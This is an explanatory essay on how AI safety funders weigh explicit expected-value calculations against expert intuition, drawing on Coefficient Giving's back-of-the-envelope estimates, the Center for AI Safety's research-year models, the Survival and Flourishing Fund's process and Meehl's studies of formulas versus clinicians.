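# When explicit expected-value models should override intuition in AI risk prioritization

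## What does it mean for a model to override intuition?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Foundations and individual donors fund much of it, and they have to choose among different kinds of projects whose effects may take years to appear or may never appear. Some funders use a written calculation to help them choose, some rely on experience, and most do a bit of both. Combining them works well enough until the calculation favors one project and experienced people favor another.

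Suppose a foundation has $1 million left to give this year and two applicants who each need all of it. One group wants to draft a safety-testing standard for AI systems and persuade a regulator to adopt it. The other wants to train new safety researchers. An analyst calculates that the standard is the better use of the money. Three programme officers with years of experience making similar grants have read the same proposals and would fund the training. When pressed, they give reasons they can't quantify: the standards group knows hardly anyone at the regulator, and the director of the training programme seemed very good.

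The analyst's tool is expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. She scores outcomes in points, one point being what a competent safety researcher gets done in a year. If the regulator adopts the standard, she counts that as 200 points, and she gives it a 10% chance. If not, the draft is still worth 10 points to whoever tries next. So the expected value is

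0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 10 = 29 points.

For the training programme she guesses an 80% chance of 25 points and a 20% chance of 5, which comes to 21. The costs are equal, so the standard wins with 29. The grant for the standard will yield either 200 points or 10, and 29 is roughly what the foundation would average if it could make the same bet many times. The ranking is also easy to reverse. If she put the chance of adoption at 5% instead of 10%, the standard would drop to 19.5, below the training programme.

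A funder can't always resolve a disagreement between a model and intuition by using both. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) reject that compromise in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, using the example of a dental school applicant. An equation predicts that he will do well, but the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school can't both admit him and reject him. Money is easier to divide than a place at a dental school, but neither of the foundation's applicants can use half a grant.

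A model overrides intuition when the funder follows the model's ranking even though the staff's intuition favours a different one. Intuition here means holistic judgment, which people reach by weighing the considerations in their heads without a stated rule for combining them. Such judgment can be careful and well informed, for example when programme officers have studied the analyst's spreadsheet for a week.

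### Five steps behind one number

An explicit model is a written calculation that uses a fixed rule to turn stated inputs into a number or a ranking. Building and using one takes several steps. Someone has to choose the factors, supply the inputs, combine them, assign values to the outcomes, and decide whether to act on the result.

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), a ranking of YouTube channels about AI risk, includes all of these steps. They scored each channel in quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. They multiplied views, video length and the share of each video that people watch by three quality weights: how much the audience matters, how well the message gets across, and how close it is to the message one wants to send.

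Choosing to count viewer minutes was already a judgment. A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, praised the three quality weights but objected that viewer minutes are the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. Better data on watch time won't settle whether minutes are the right proxy.

Some of the inputs were measured and others were guessed. A script collected view counts from YouTube. Where creators sent no figures, Abramovitch and Chen generally assumed, based on conversations with creators, that people watch 33% of a video. The audience weight is a guess on a scale that normally runs from 0.1 to 100. When one creator put his own viewing time and costs into the formula, the score for his short videos rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch welcomed data corrections in general but stood by the original cost figure because he counts unpaid hours as a cost.

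The weight for the message, which runs from −1 to 1, is explicitly a value judgment. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and who cares half as much about a call to pause AI, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause. Such values can reverse a choice even when nobody disputes the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example using expected utility, which is expected value with each outcome scored by how preferable it is. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She scores getting wet at 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, her order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 to 4. The analyst's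 200 points for an adopted standard therefore deserve as much suspicion as her 10%.

A formula replaces human judgment at the step where the numbers are combined. Once Abramovitch and Chen had their numbers, they multiplied them, and anyone who multiplies the same numbers gets the same ranking.

People who build explicit models still tend to use judgment when they make the final decision. In *How valuable are BOTECs* (2026), a participant in a residency programme for AI safety projects estimated how much time joint hiring rounds for several organisations would save. (A BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation.) The participant estimated that each hour of work would save between 2.16 and 16.2 hours of other people's time, but still concluded that the project wasn't worth pursuing for its impact alone. Abramovitch and Chen likewise did not think their ranking should cause large shifts in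 funding.

Standard decision theory leaves no gap between calculating expected utility and deciding what to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), splits the standard theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for aggregating them. The norm covers how to combine utilities and probabilities, and it also requires a rational person to prefer whatever has the higher expected utility. Funders who compute the number and then treat it as one consideration among several accept the calculation without committing to the preference.

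Intuition therefore enters almost everywhere, and the disagreement is narrower than "model versus intuition" suggests. Grove and Meehl distinguish the kind of data from the way of combining them. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", and a psychologist can interpret test scores without one. The programme officers could rate the training director from 1 to 5, and the analyst could add the rating to her spreadsheet. They would still disagree about whether a fixed rule or a person should combine the ratings, and whether anyone may override the result.

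A model can replace intuition in combining judgments while people still supply the values and the facts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts an example from 1974, when the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Each side argued for or against particular bullets, so policymakers were acting as ballistics experts and the experts as policymakers. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do. Their answers amounted to three goals: stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored each bullet on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each goal should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally and added the scores. The city council and the other parties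 accepted the resulting choice.

A model can also inform a decision without settling it. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A "sequence" thinker relies on a single chain of estimates. In the essay's example, she cuts the space charity's estimate by a factor of 8,000 to account for speculation, weak organisation, expert opinion and track record, and it still wins. A "cluster" thinker does a similar calculation but treats it as one perspective among several, and limits the weight of any perspective that is uncertain. The two differ in how much they let the calculation decide, and GiveWell points out that this isn't a contrast between expected value and intuition, since both thinkers calculate.

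### Formulas, unfitted weights, heuristics and Fermi estimates

People who defend "using a model" often cite evidence about one kind of procedure in support of another. Four kinds matter here.

An actuarial formula takes its weights from recorded past outcomes. Examples include an insurer's life table and an equation, fitted to earlier students, that predicts college grades from test scores and school records. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per factor before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. With five factors, the foundation would need 75 to 100 finished grants, all scored the same way at the start and again at the end.

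Dawes calls a formula whose weights aren't fitted to data an improper linear model. Someone picks the factors, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, using weights that are equal, which is the simplest case, or that come from intuition. In his example, graduate applicants have test scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would give the grades almost no influence. This method can be used without a record of outcomes. Dawes imagines an admissions committee that wants to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody could assess until at least 20 years after the students finish. The committee can still list what probably contributes to it, but it needs to know whether each factor helps or hurts, and that this stays true whatever the other scores are.

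A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. Psychologists use the word more broadly. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) includes unconscious processes, so some intuition is heuristic too. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a rule for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5, so patients aged 63 and 90 get the same answer. The rule can stop after the first answer, and it never adds up the answers. A funder's version might be to back only founders who have already finished a project of the same kind.

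The analyst's calculation is a Fermi estimate rather than any of these. A Fermi estimate is a rough figure made by multiplying or adding several guessed components, and funders call it a BOTEC, or back-of-the-envelope calculation. *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025), from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, includes an example from a health grant for a trial of statins, a cheap heart drug, against tuberculosis. Staff valued success at $54 billion in the funder's own unit of social benefit, multiplied by a 40% chance of success, and divided by $7 million in costs to get a return of about 3,000 to one. More than a year after making the grant, they thought 30% would have been a better guess, and that the grant would bring the drug into use three years sooner rather than the one year they had assumed.

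Because a Fermi estimate multiplies its inputs, it is more sensitive to an error in one of them than a sum of scores is. Tripling one factor triples the estimate. In a sum of five equally weighted scores, an error in one score affects only that score's contribution to the total.

| Procedure | Data | Feedback | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial formula | Many past cases, scored alike | Recorded outcomes, to set the weights | New cases resemble the old ones |
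| Unfitted weights | Comparable scores for today's options | None to build it, some to check it | Each factor points in a known direction |
| Heuristic | One or a few facts per option | Enough to learn which facts to trust | Those few facts separate good options from bad |
| Fermi estimate | A guess or measurement for every component | None to build it, some to correct the guesser | The chain of components has no missing link |

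All four can count as mechanical prediction, which means prediction by a fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Grove and Meehl warn that many mechanical procedures are not actuarial, even though every actuarial procedure is mechanical. A Fermi estimate is repeatable only when the inputs are the same, and two analysts who read the same proposal will usually write down different ones.

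### Where a guess can get support

The analyst could reach her 10% by starting from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) gives the example of a 50% chance that a drug in a Phase 1 trial goes on to Phase 2, a base rate that Coefficient Giving uses. Staff then adjust the figure up or down for the specific drug.

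The set of past cases behind a base rate is the reference class, and choosing it again takes judgment. Grove and Meehl use the example of Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. He was 75, an age for which there are ample statistics. His damaged heart valve raised his risk, while walking five miles a day and having given up smoking lowered it. Each of these facts puts him in a different class, and each class gives a correct frequency but a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable figure. But classes get small fast, since ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 of them. If the analyst counts every standard that outsiders ever proposed to a regulator, she will have plenty of cases of doubtful relevance, but if she counts only standards for testing advanced AI, she might find just a handful of relevant ones.

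Feedback, meaning prompt and unambiguous evidence of whether a judgment was right, would help her even more. Grove and Meehl tell clinics that they can easily get it by having a clerk tally hits and misses, then checking the record after a few hundred cases. A foundation that makes thirty grants a year would need many years to reach a few hundred, and a "hit" may be hard to define. The foundation's decisions also affect the outcomes it records. Dawes notes that admissions officers feel vindicated when a student they admitted does well, although the programme deserves much of the credit. Similarly, a grant helps the chosen project succeed, and the funder rarely learns what the rejected project would have done with the money.

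Model uncertainty is the chance that a calculation has the wrong structure or lacks a factor, as distinct from having imprecise inputs. The argument over YouTube channels involved both problems. One creator corrected an input when he reported that viewers watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts, where the ranking assumed 33%. The objection that minutes watched are the wrong thing to count was about the structure. An analyst can express doubt about an input by trying a low and a high value, but the resulting range doesn't account for a missing factor, because that factor isn't in the formula.

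All this makes it hard to apply the evidence for formulas to AI risk. Most of that evidence comes from repeated predictions with recorded outcomes, such as which students get good grades, which parolees reoffend and which patients recover. The research goes back to the 1920s and picked up after the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in a 1954 book. People who choose among AI risks have few finished cases, and they guess many of their inputs. If a feared catastrophe never happens, nobody can say which grant prevented it, or whether it was ever going to happen. The programme officers lack this feedback too, so whatever their experience has taught them, they didn't learn it by seeing which grants prevented AI catastrophes.

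## How do AI safety funders and researchers use explicit estimates?

Funders make these estimates even though the inputs are guesses. The fullest public account comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). It mostly covers health and animal welfare, so it is better evidence of how a large funder uses back-of-the-envelope calculations than of how funders choose AI grants.

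### A bar of 2,000 for health grants

In May 2025 Coefficient Giving put the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants at a return of slightly over 2,000x, where 1x is the good done per dollar by giving money to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy explained in a footnote to the forum version that a return this high is possible because the funder counts income gains in percentage terms, so an extra dollar does far more good for a very poor person. The funder also values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a health grant clears the bar if it buys a healthy year for about $50.

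The estimate for one grant, which aimed to get a cheap handheld device accepted as an official method of testing paint for lead, needed a long chain of guesses. Staff gave acceptance a 50% chance. They assumed that countries with 20% of the burden would then adopt the device, that paint causes 5% of lead exposure in poorer countries, and that adoption would cut exposure from paint by 32%. Multiplying these figures gives an expected reduction of 0.16% in a burden that staff value at $2.3 trillion. Staff then gave the development of the method 10% of the credit, multiplied by eight for the years it would save, and took 80% of the result as the funder's share. They estimated $2.3 billion of benefit for about $350,000, or roughly 6,500x.

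Open Philanthropy's staff moved each input to the pessimistic end of its range, one at a time, and the return stayed above 2,000x every time. This test is weaker than it sounds because it never combines pessimistic inputs. If countries with 10% of the burden adopt the device and developing it deserves 5% of the credit, both of which are within the staff's ranges, the return falls to about 1,600x, which is below the bar. The staff specified full probability distributions and simulated the outcomes only "in rare cases". They wanted the calculation mainly to find out what would have to be true for a grant to clear the bar, so that they knew which assumptions to check.

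Intuition also helps set the bar for funding. Open Philanthropy requires a group that raises money for effective charities to bring in $2 for every $1 it spends. Some of its reasons came from modelling, such as the chance that donors would have given the money to charity anyway. It added that, intuitively, it isn't excited about spending a dollar to raise slightly more than a dollar, and it called the size of the margin subjective. One applicant's ratio was 2.27, so it would have missed the bar if staff had credited it with 12% less money.

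Drafting a BOTEC now takes less work. In *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, Webster (2026) describes a web app, built by a colleague at Coefficient Giving, that uses AI to turn a grant idea into a BOTEC. A grant investigator still has to review the output. The app saves the work of setting up the chain, but somebody has to decide whether 50% is a sensible chance for the paint device, and people may find it harder to doubt a figure that is already filled in. Webster also warns that AI can make staff feel faster when they are only producing more text.

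### Do the AI teams use the same method?

Coefficient Giving has published no sign that it uses explicit estimates for its AI grants. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen explain the grants through principles, such as concentrating on the highest-stakes risks and supporting experts who disagree with the funder and with one another. They describe trying different theories of how grants might help and adapting as they learn. The essay contains no numerical funding threshold or back-of-the-envelope calculation.

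The AI teams do have some kind of funding bar. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from May 2026, reports that they expect to make around $1 billion in grants that year with money from Good Ventures, the funder's main partner. In the discussion below the post, a team leader says some groups could put more money to good use and still fall short of "our ROI bar" (return on investment). He gives no figure for the bar and doesn't explain how staff estimate the return.

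An older figure covers AI catastrophe as a whole. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay commissioned by the charity adviser SoGive, cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned a value of $200 trillion for saving the world. That equals $20 billion for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk removed. But the essay interprets this value as meant to show when existential risk work beats global health grants, and the figure doesn't help anyone choose between two AI grants.

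Ranking proposals is only part of the staff's work. They read a proposal, investigate it, and write a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. They also look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, in which case there may be no list of options to rank. Staff are also short of time, because according to the hiring post, a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year. Still, an hour of arithmetic is little time to spend on a $1 million grant, so if the AI teams skip it, distrust of the inputs seems a likelier reason than lack of time.

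Around 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that gives heavily to AI safety, guessed that they wrote an explicit back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC) for 5 to 20% of grants. Managers decided for themselves when to write one, and might skip it if they had already modelled a similar grant. A second manager had done BOTECs for whole classes of grants, such as independent researchers and websites, and then used rough heuristics for individual cases. Another reasoned about expected value without writing down the estimates, by comparing each proposal with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, this manager asked whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants.

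### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, went much further in 2023, when it published models of its own programmes for bringing people into safety research. The models' unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. The models count a professor as ten such scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one.

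For each participant, the calculation runs over the 60 years after the programme starts:

Quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) equal scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over all years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI).

The modellers estimate each participant's QARYs with and without the programme, multiply the difference by the number of participants, and divide by the cost. In their simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers. With the programme, each spends 60 years on research that is 1% as relevant as adversarial robustness. Without it, their work would have no relevance. The gain is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

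Estimates for real programmes need more adjustments. The table shows how the Center's estimates for three programmes, in QARYs per $1 million, changed as it added factors. The programmes were a $5,200 social and a $110,000 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and a $65,000 contest to detect "trojans", which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model.

| Factors included so far | Social | Workshop | Contest |
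|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Type of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving the field, time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

The contest's estimate dropped in the second row because the contest attracted a large share of engineers, while the other two drew more professors. Every estimate fell about fourteenfold in the last row, mostly because the Center values research 20% less for each year it lies in the future. The Center argues that a new research topic often grows exponentially, so people who start early have an outsized influence on it. With this discount, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety research has to wait for more advanced AI could reasonably assume that research gains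 value over time instead. If it gains 20% each year, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. Student programmes produce research later than events for professionals do, so which of the two looks better may depend on this one number.

The estimates for student programmes were all lower. The Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high-school students, produced an estimated 4.7 QARYs per $1 million, a university student group 140, and undergraduate research stipends 340. For comparison, the estimate for paying a very able scientist to work on trojans for a year was 170.

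According to these figures, the social was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. A gap that large is a reason to doubt the inputs, and one reader went through the published code. The estimate for the social seemed to depend on attendees' later research becoming about a quarter more relevant, equivalent to roughly half a research year per guest, which the reader found surprising for a social event. The Center had warned that its methods for estimating relevance weren't robust, and that two plausible views of relevance could lead to final impact estimates that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Most assumptions in the student models came second-hand "following a short moment of thought".

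The Center said it intended the models to support strategic decisions, not determine them, and it read the results that way. The social came first by a wide margin, but it can't absorb much more money, so the Center did not conclude that workshops and contests were a waste.

The models may be more useful for comparing versions of the same programme. A workshop with $75,000 less prize money scored 7,000 instead of 3,300. Both estimates rest on nearly all the same guesses, so an error in how much attendees change their research would raise or lower both scores. The comparison depends on whether the prize money attracts many extra entrants, which an organiser can find out. A contest on a different topic scored 9,900 instead of 390, but that improvement depends mainly on the Center's guess that the new topic is ten times as relevant as trojans.

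QARYs count only researchers' work, and the Center acknowledges that they exclude work by politicians and lobbyists. The foundation choosing between a testing standard and a training programme therefore couldn't use QARYs to evaluate the standard.

### The value of one more researcher

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to estimate the dollar value of a career in AI safety. The alternative was to start companies and donate the proceeds, so the estimate measures the career's value in donations to GiveWell's recommended charities.

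One estimate of the value of a student's career in AI safety research starts with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of total safety research to date removes 5% of that risk. The student would graduate in 2029 and have about 3.6 working years before AI overtakes human researchers. Because junior researchers produce less than senior ones, the career adds only 1.7 researcher-years to a total of roughly 15,000. Only 30% of this contribution counts, since someone else might have done the job as well. About 90 billion people are at stake, including future generations, whom the student discounts for the chance that something else wipes them out first. By this estimate, the career is equivalent to donating about $5.1 million a year.

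The student meant these inputs to be modest, and lowering the risk to 0.38% still leaves about $2.5 million a year. But the student had the least confidence in the 5% and could find no measurement of it, only a forum comment that suggested 5 to 10%.

A reader objected that the model left out the possibility that safety research does harm. In the reader's view, much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student asked whether one could add this as another input: say, a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction would then be

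0.90 × 10% − 0.10 × 10% = 8%.

On those numbers, accounting for the objection lowers the value by a fifth. If the benefits and harms are equal in size, the career is a bad idea only if the chance of harm exceeds 50%.

The reader replied that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why earlier safety work did harm and how to avoid doing more, and that building this theory matters more than adjusting the inputs. He seems right, because a 10% chance of harm is an average over very different projects, and someone who knows which kinds of work tend to backfire can avoid them. But the arithmetic is worth doing, because it shows how pessimistic a person has to be before the objection is decisive.

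### From benchmark scores to the risk of misuse

The career estimate takes its catastrophe risk from forecasters' overall judgments. Some researchers are instead trying to derive risk estimates from AI models' measured performance on standard tests. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses expert judgment to estimate risk from such test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to hacking.

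The cybersecurity paper first estimates the harm from each of a set of attack scenarios if attackers had no help from AI. Experts then estimate how AI changes each factor, given a model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test hacking skills. They follow a Delphi process, answering separately, then seeing the group's answers and revising their own if they wish. The researchers also compare the experts' estimates with ones from language models. They link the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the ones that feed into it, and draw thousands of samples from it to get a range for the total harm.

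Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each attempt two cyberattacks a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose experts believe that a model with a certain Cybench score would let each group attempt three attacks a year and succeed 15% of the time. The expected harm would rise to $22.5 million a year. An analyst can separate the effect of more attempts from that of a higher success rate, which might help a funder choose which defence to fund.

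The benchmark score is measured, but converting it to a 15% success rate takes judgment. That conversion gets harder as AI improves, because once AI systems have nearly solved a benchmark, their scores no longer separate good hackers from superb ones. A funder also needs to estimate how much of the extra $12.5 million a particular grant would prevent, which these risk models don't do.

### One grant, worked through

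In this illustrative estimate, a foundation is considering a $10 million grant to expand the field of AI safety. The inputs are round numbers chosen to be easy to follow, and no funder has endorsed them.

- The risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 10%.
- Doubling the size of the field would remove 5% of that risk, which is 0.5 percentage points.
- The grant pays for 2% of a doubling.

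The reduction in risk is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

Among 8 billion people, that comes to 800,000 expected lives saved, so a $10 million grant costs $12.50 per life. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $3,000 to $5,500. Against a round benchmark of $5,000, the grant looks 400 times as cost-effective.

The 2% figure has some basis, though the other two inputs have less. The field had about 1,100 people in 2025. Paying another 1,100 people $90,000 a year each for five years would cost about $500 million, and $10 million is 2% of that.

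The next table changes one input at a time. The risk ranges from 0.38%, the probability that superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave for extinction from AI by 2100, to 50%. For the effect of a doubling, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* guesses that the whole AI safety community has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. If a doubling achieved the same reduction, it would remove between 0.1% and 20% of a 10% risk. The range for the grant's share uses the same essay's figures of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, for three to seven years. The last row allows for future generations, with the Pennsylvania student's 90 billion as the high end.

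| Input | Starting value | Range | Cost per expected life | Times better than $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 10% | 0.38% to 50% | $329 to $2.50 | 15 to 2,000 |
| Share of risk a doubling removes | 5% | 0.1% to 20% | $625 to $3.13 | 8 to 1,600 |
| Grant's share of a doubling | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% | $28 to $5.81 | 180 to 860 |
| People at stake | 8 billion | 8 to 90 billion | $12.50 to $1.11 | 400 to 4,500 |

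The result depends most on the share of risk that a doubling removes, which changes it by a factor of 200, compared with about 130 for the risk of catastrophe, 11 for the number of people and 5 for the grant's share. Different ranges could reverse the order of the first two. The effect of a doubling is also the only one of the four that could be negative. If safety research does harm, the grant would increase deaths at any level of risk. A foundation with a month for research should spend most of it estimating this effect.

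A funder can also run the calculation backwards, as Open Philanthropy's staff do. For the grant to be no better than the benchmark, a doubling would have to remove just 0.0125% of the risk. Someone who believes that safety research helps at all will find it hard to give an estimate that low. But several inputs can be wrong at once, and a funder should heavily discount a figure as speculative as 400 before acting on it.

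The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have paid for the same work. If only 30% of the work depends on the grant (the share the student used for a career), the grant saves 240,000 expected lives at about $42 each and is 120 times better than the benchmark.

Even if the grant is 400 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, it may not be a good buy for an AI safety funder, whose alternatives are other AI safety grants. The grant buys one basis point of risk reduction for $10 million. The thresholds essay estimates that funders could bring existential risk to zero by spending all their money if each basis point cost about $5.4 million, with a range from $1.5 million to $13 million. The grant costs nearly twice the central figure.

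### When the arithmetic sets the amounts

Some funders use a formula to allocate money. In May 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched a fund that pools donations and splits them among other funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The fund determines the split with an explicit model developed from the cost-effectiveness tool that Rethink Priorities built for comparing causes.

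In the model described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, researchers first simulate each fund's results thousands or millions of times, using units suited to the fund's work, such as years of human life or of chicken suffering. They then define several "worldviews", which differ on how much animals matter, how much weight to give the distant future and how much risk to accept. The model scores every fund under each worldview. It then uses six methods of compromising between the worldviews, each of which produces an allocation, and the final split is a weighted average of the six. The model allocates the money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives more.

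Rethink Priorities argues that nobody can hold the many weights and estimates involved in their head and apply them consistently, so people who try will fall back on whatever is most salient. It sees little reason to think that implicit models do any better. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down but a weaker one for following the result, since an explicit model can be consistent and still be wrong.

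The model still depends on judgment. One setting gives less weight to the most favourable 2.5% of simulated outcomes, and Rethink Priorities says a different cut-off would have produced different results. Small changes in how the model divides extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear causes can move a large part of the money. The model also leaves out the researchers' confidence in particular grantmakers, which is close to what the three programme officers relied on when they preferred the training programme.

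In the comments on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, a reader complained that many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk and none seemed to specialise in global health. The reader thought their leanings could affect the outcome, since they had perhaps hundreds of subjective choices to make. Rethink Priorities' chief executive disputed this picture of the staff, but agreed that every organisation in the field is biased, including his own. He said that was a reason to publish the assumptions, so that critics could point to the ones they thought were wrong. Publishing them works well for a prominent input such as the moral weight of a chicken, but less well when a hundred small choices each look reasonable and happen to lean the same way.

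The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors on grants, uses a formula to calculate amounts for individual organisations, most of them in AI safety. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2025 round had twelve evaluators, called recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender specifies how much good an additional dollar would do at each grant size. Tallinn specifies how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines these inputs into grant amounts, which Tallinn can then adjust. The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants that round.

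Recommenders can draw their curves on intuition. One commenter on Coefficient Giving's hiring post, who has sometimes served as a recommender, said the process moves millions of dollars on common-sense grounds, such as a group seeming good and underfunded. Panels can reach very different results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, got $46,000 from the main panel and $1,561,000 from a panel with a special interest in freedom, though the panels' different aims may explain part of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes plans for a main track of $10 million to $20 million the following year, again with six recommenders.

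None of these funders seems to have published how often a calculation disagreed with staff judgment, or which of the two the funder followed. The thresholds essay says grant evaluators more often rely on expert intuition, but gives no count. The closest figure is the Long-Term Future Fund manager's guess that somebody wrote a calculation for 5 to 20% of grants, whether or not it changed the decision.

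## When do statistical formulas beat expert judgment?

Researchers in other fields have tested formulas against experts by asking both to predict what the same people will do, then counting which was right more often. AI safety funders have no similar count.

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's 1928 study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois state prisons. Burgess had 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, his age and whether he had held a job before. For each fact, he worked out which categories of men broke parole less often than average. He then gave each man one point for every fact that put him in such a category, and added up the points.

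*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the results for 1,000 men. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points broke parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Comparing their predictions with the score requires a cut-off for how many points count as a prediction of success. Recht (2025) uses ten in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock quotes the figures from Meehl's book, which match a cut-off of seven.

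| Predictor | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off at ten | 86% | 51% |
| Score, cut-off at seven | 76% | 69% |

With a cut-off of ten, the score does at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts. It also covers every man, whereas the psychiatrists called an unknown number of cases doubtful. The score had one advantage, because Burgess used the same men's records to decide which categories earned a point. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters because there were so many men and the factors were chosen in advance.

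The psychiatrists were easy to beat, though. Of the 1,000 men, 715 kept their parole, so predicting success for all of them would have been right 715 times. The score was right 722 times with a cut-off of ten and 757 times with a cut-off of seven. At best, it made about 15% fewer errors than the blanket prediction. Later parole tables did little better; according to Schuessler, 22 published tables cut errors by 16% on average. A foundation that scores its applicants should also compare its scores with a blanket prediction, because if 90% of grantees finish their projects, predicting that everyone will finish is right 90% of the time.

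### Same facts, two ways of combining them

Meehl's question in 1954 was narrow. He asked whether a formula or an expert predicts a decision's outcome more accurately when both have the same fixed set of data and only a few outcomes are possible. Recht points out that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He also warned that nearly all of them predicted recovery from a major psychosis, reoffending, or success in school or training.

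In one of these studies, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota with an equation that used only their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had both numbers, along with other test results, an eight-page form from each student and an interview. The clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the grades perfectly, and 0 that they were no guide.)

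*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The studies covered diagnosis, response to treatment, success in jobs and training, parole violation, violence and business bankruptcy. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than expert judgment on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16%.

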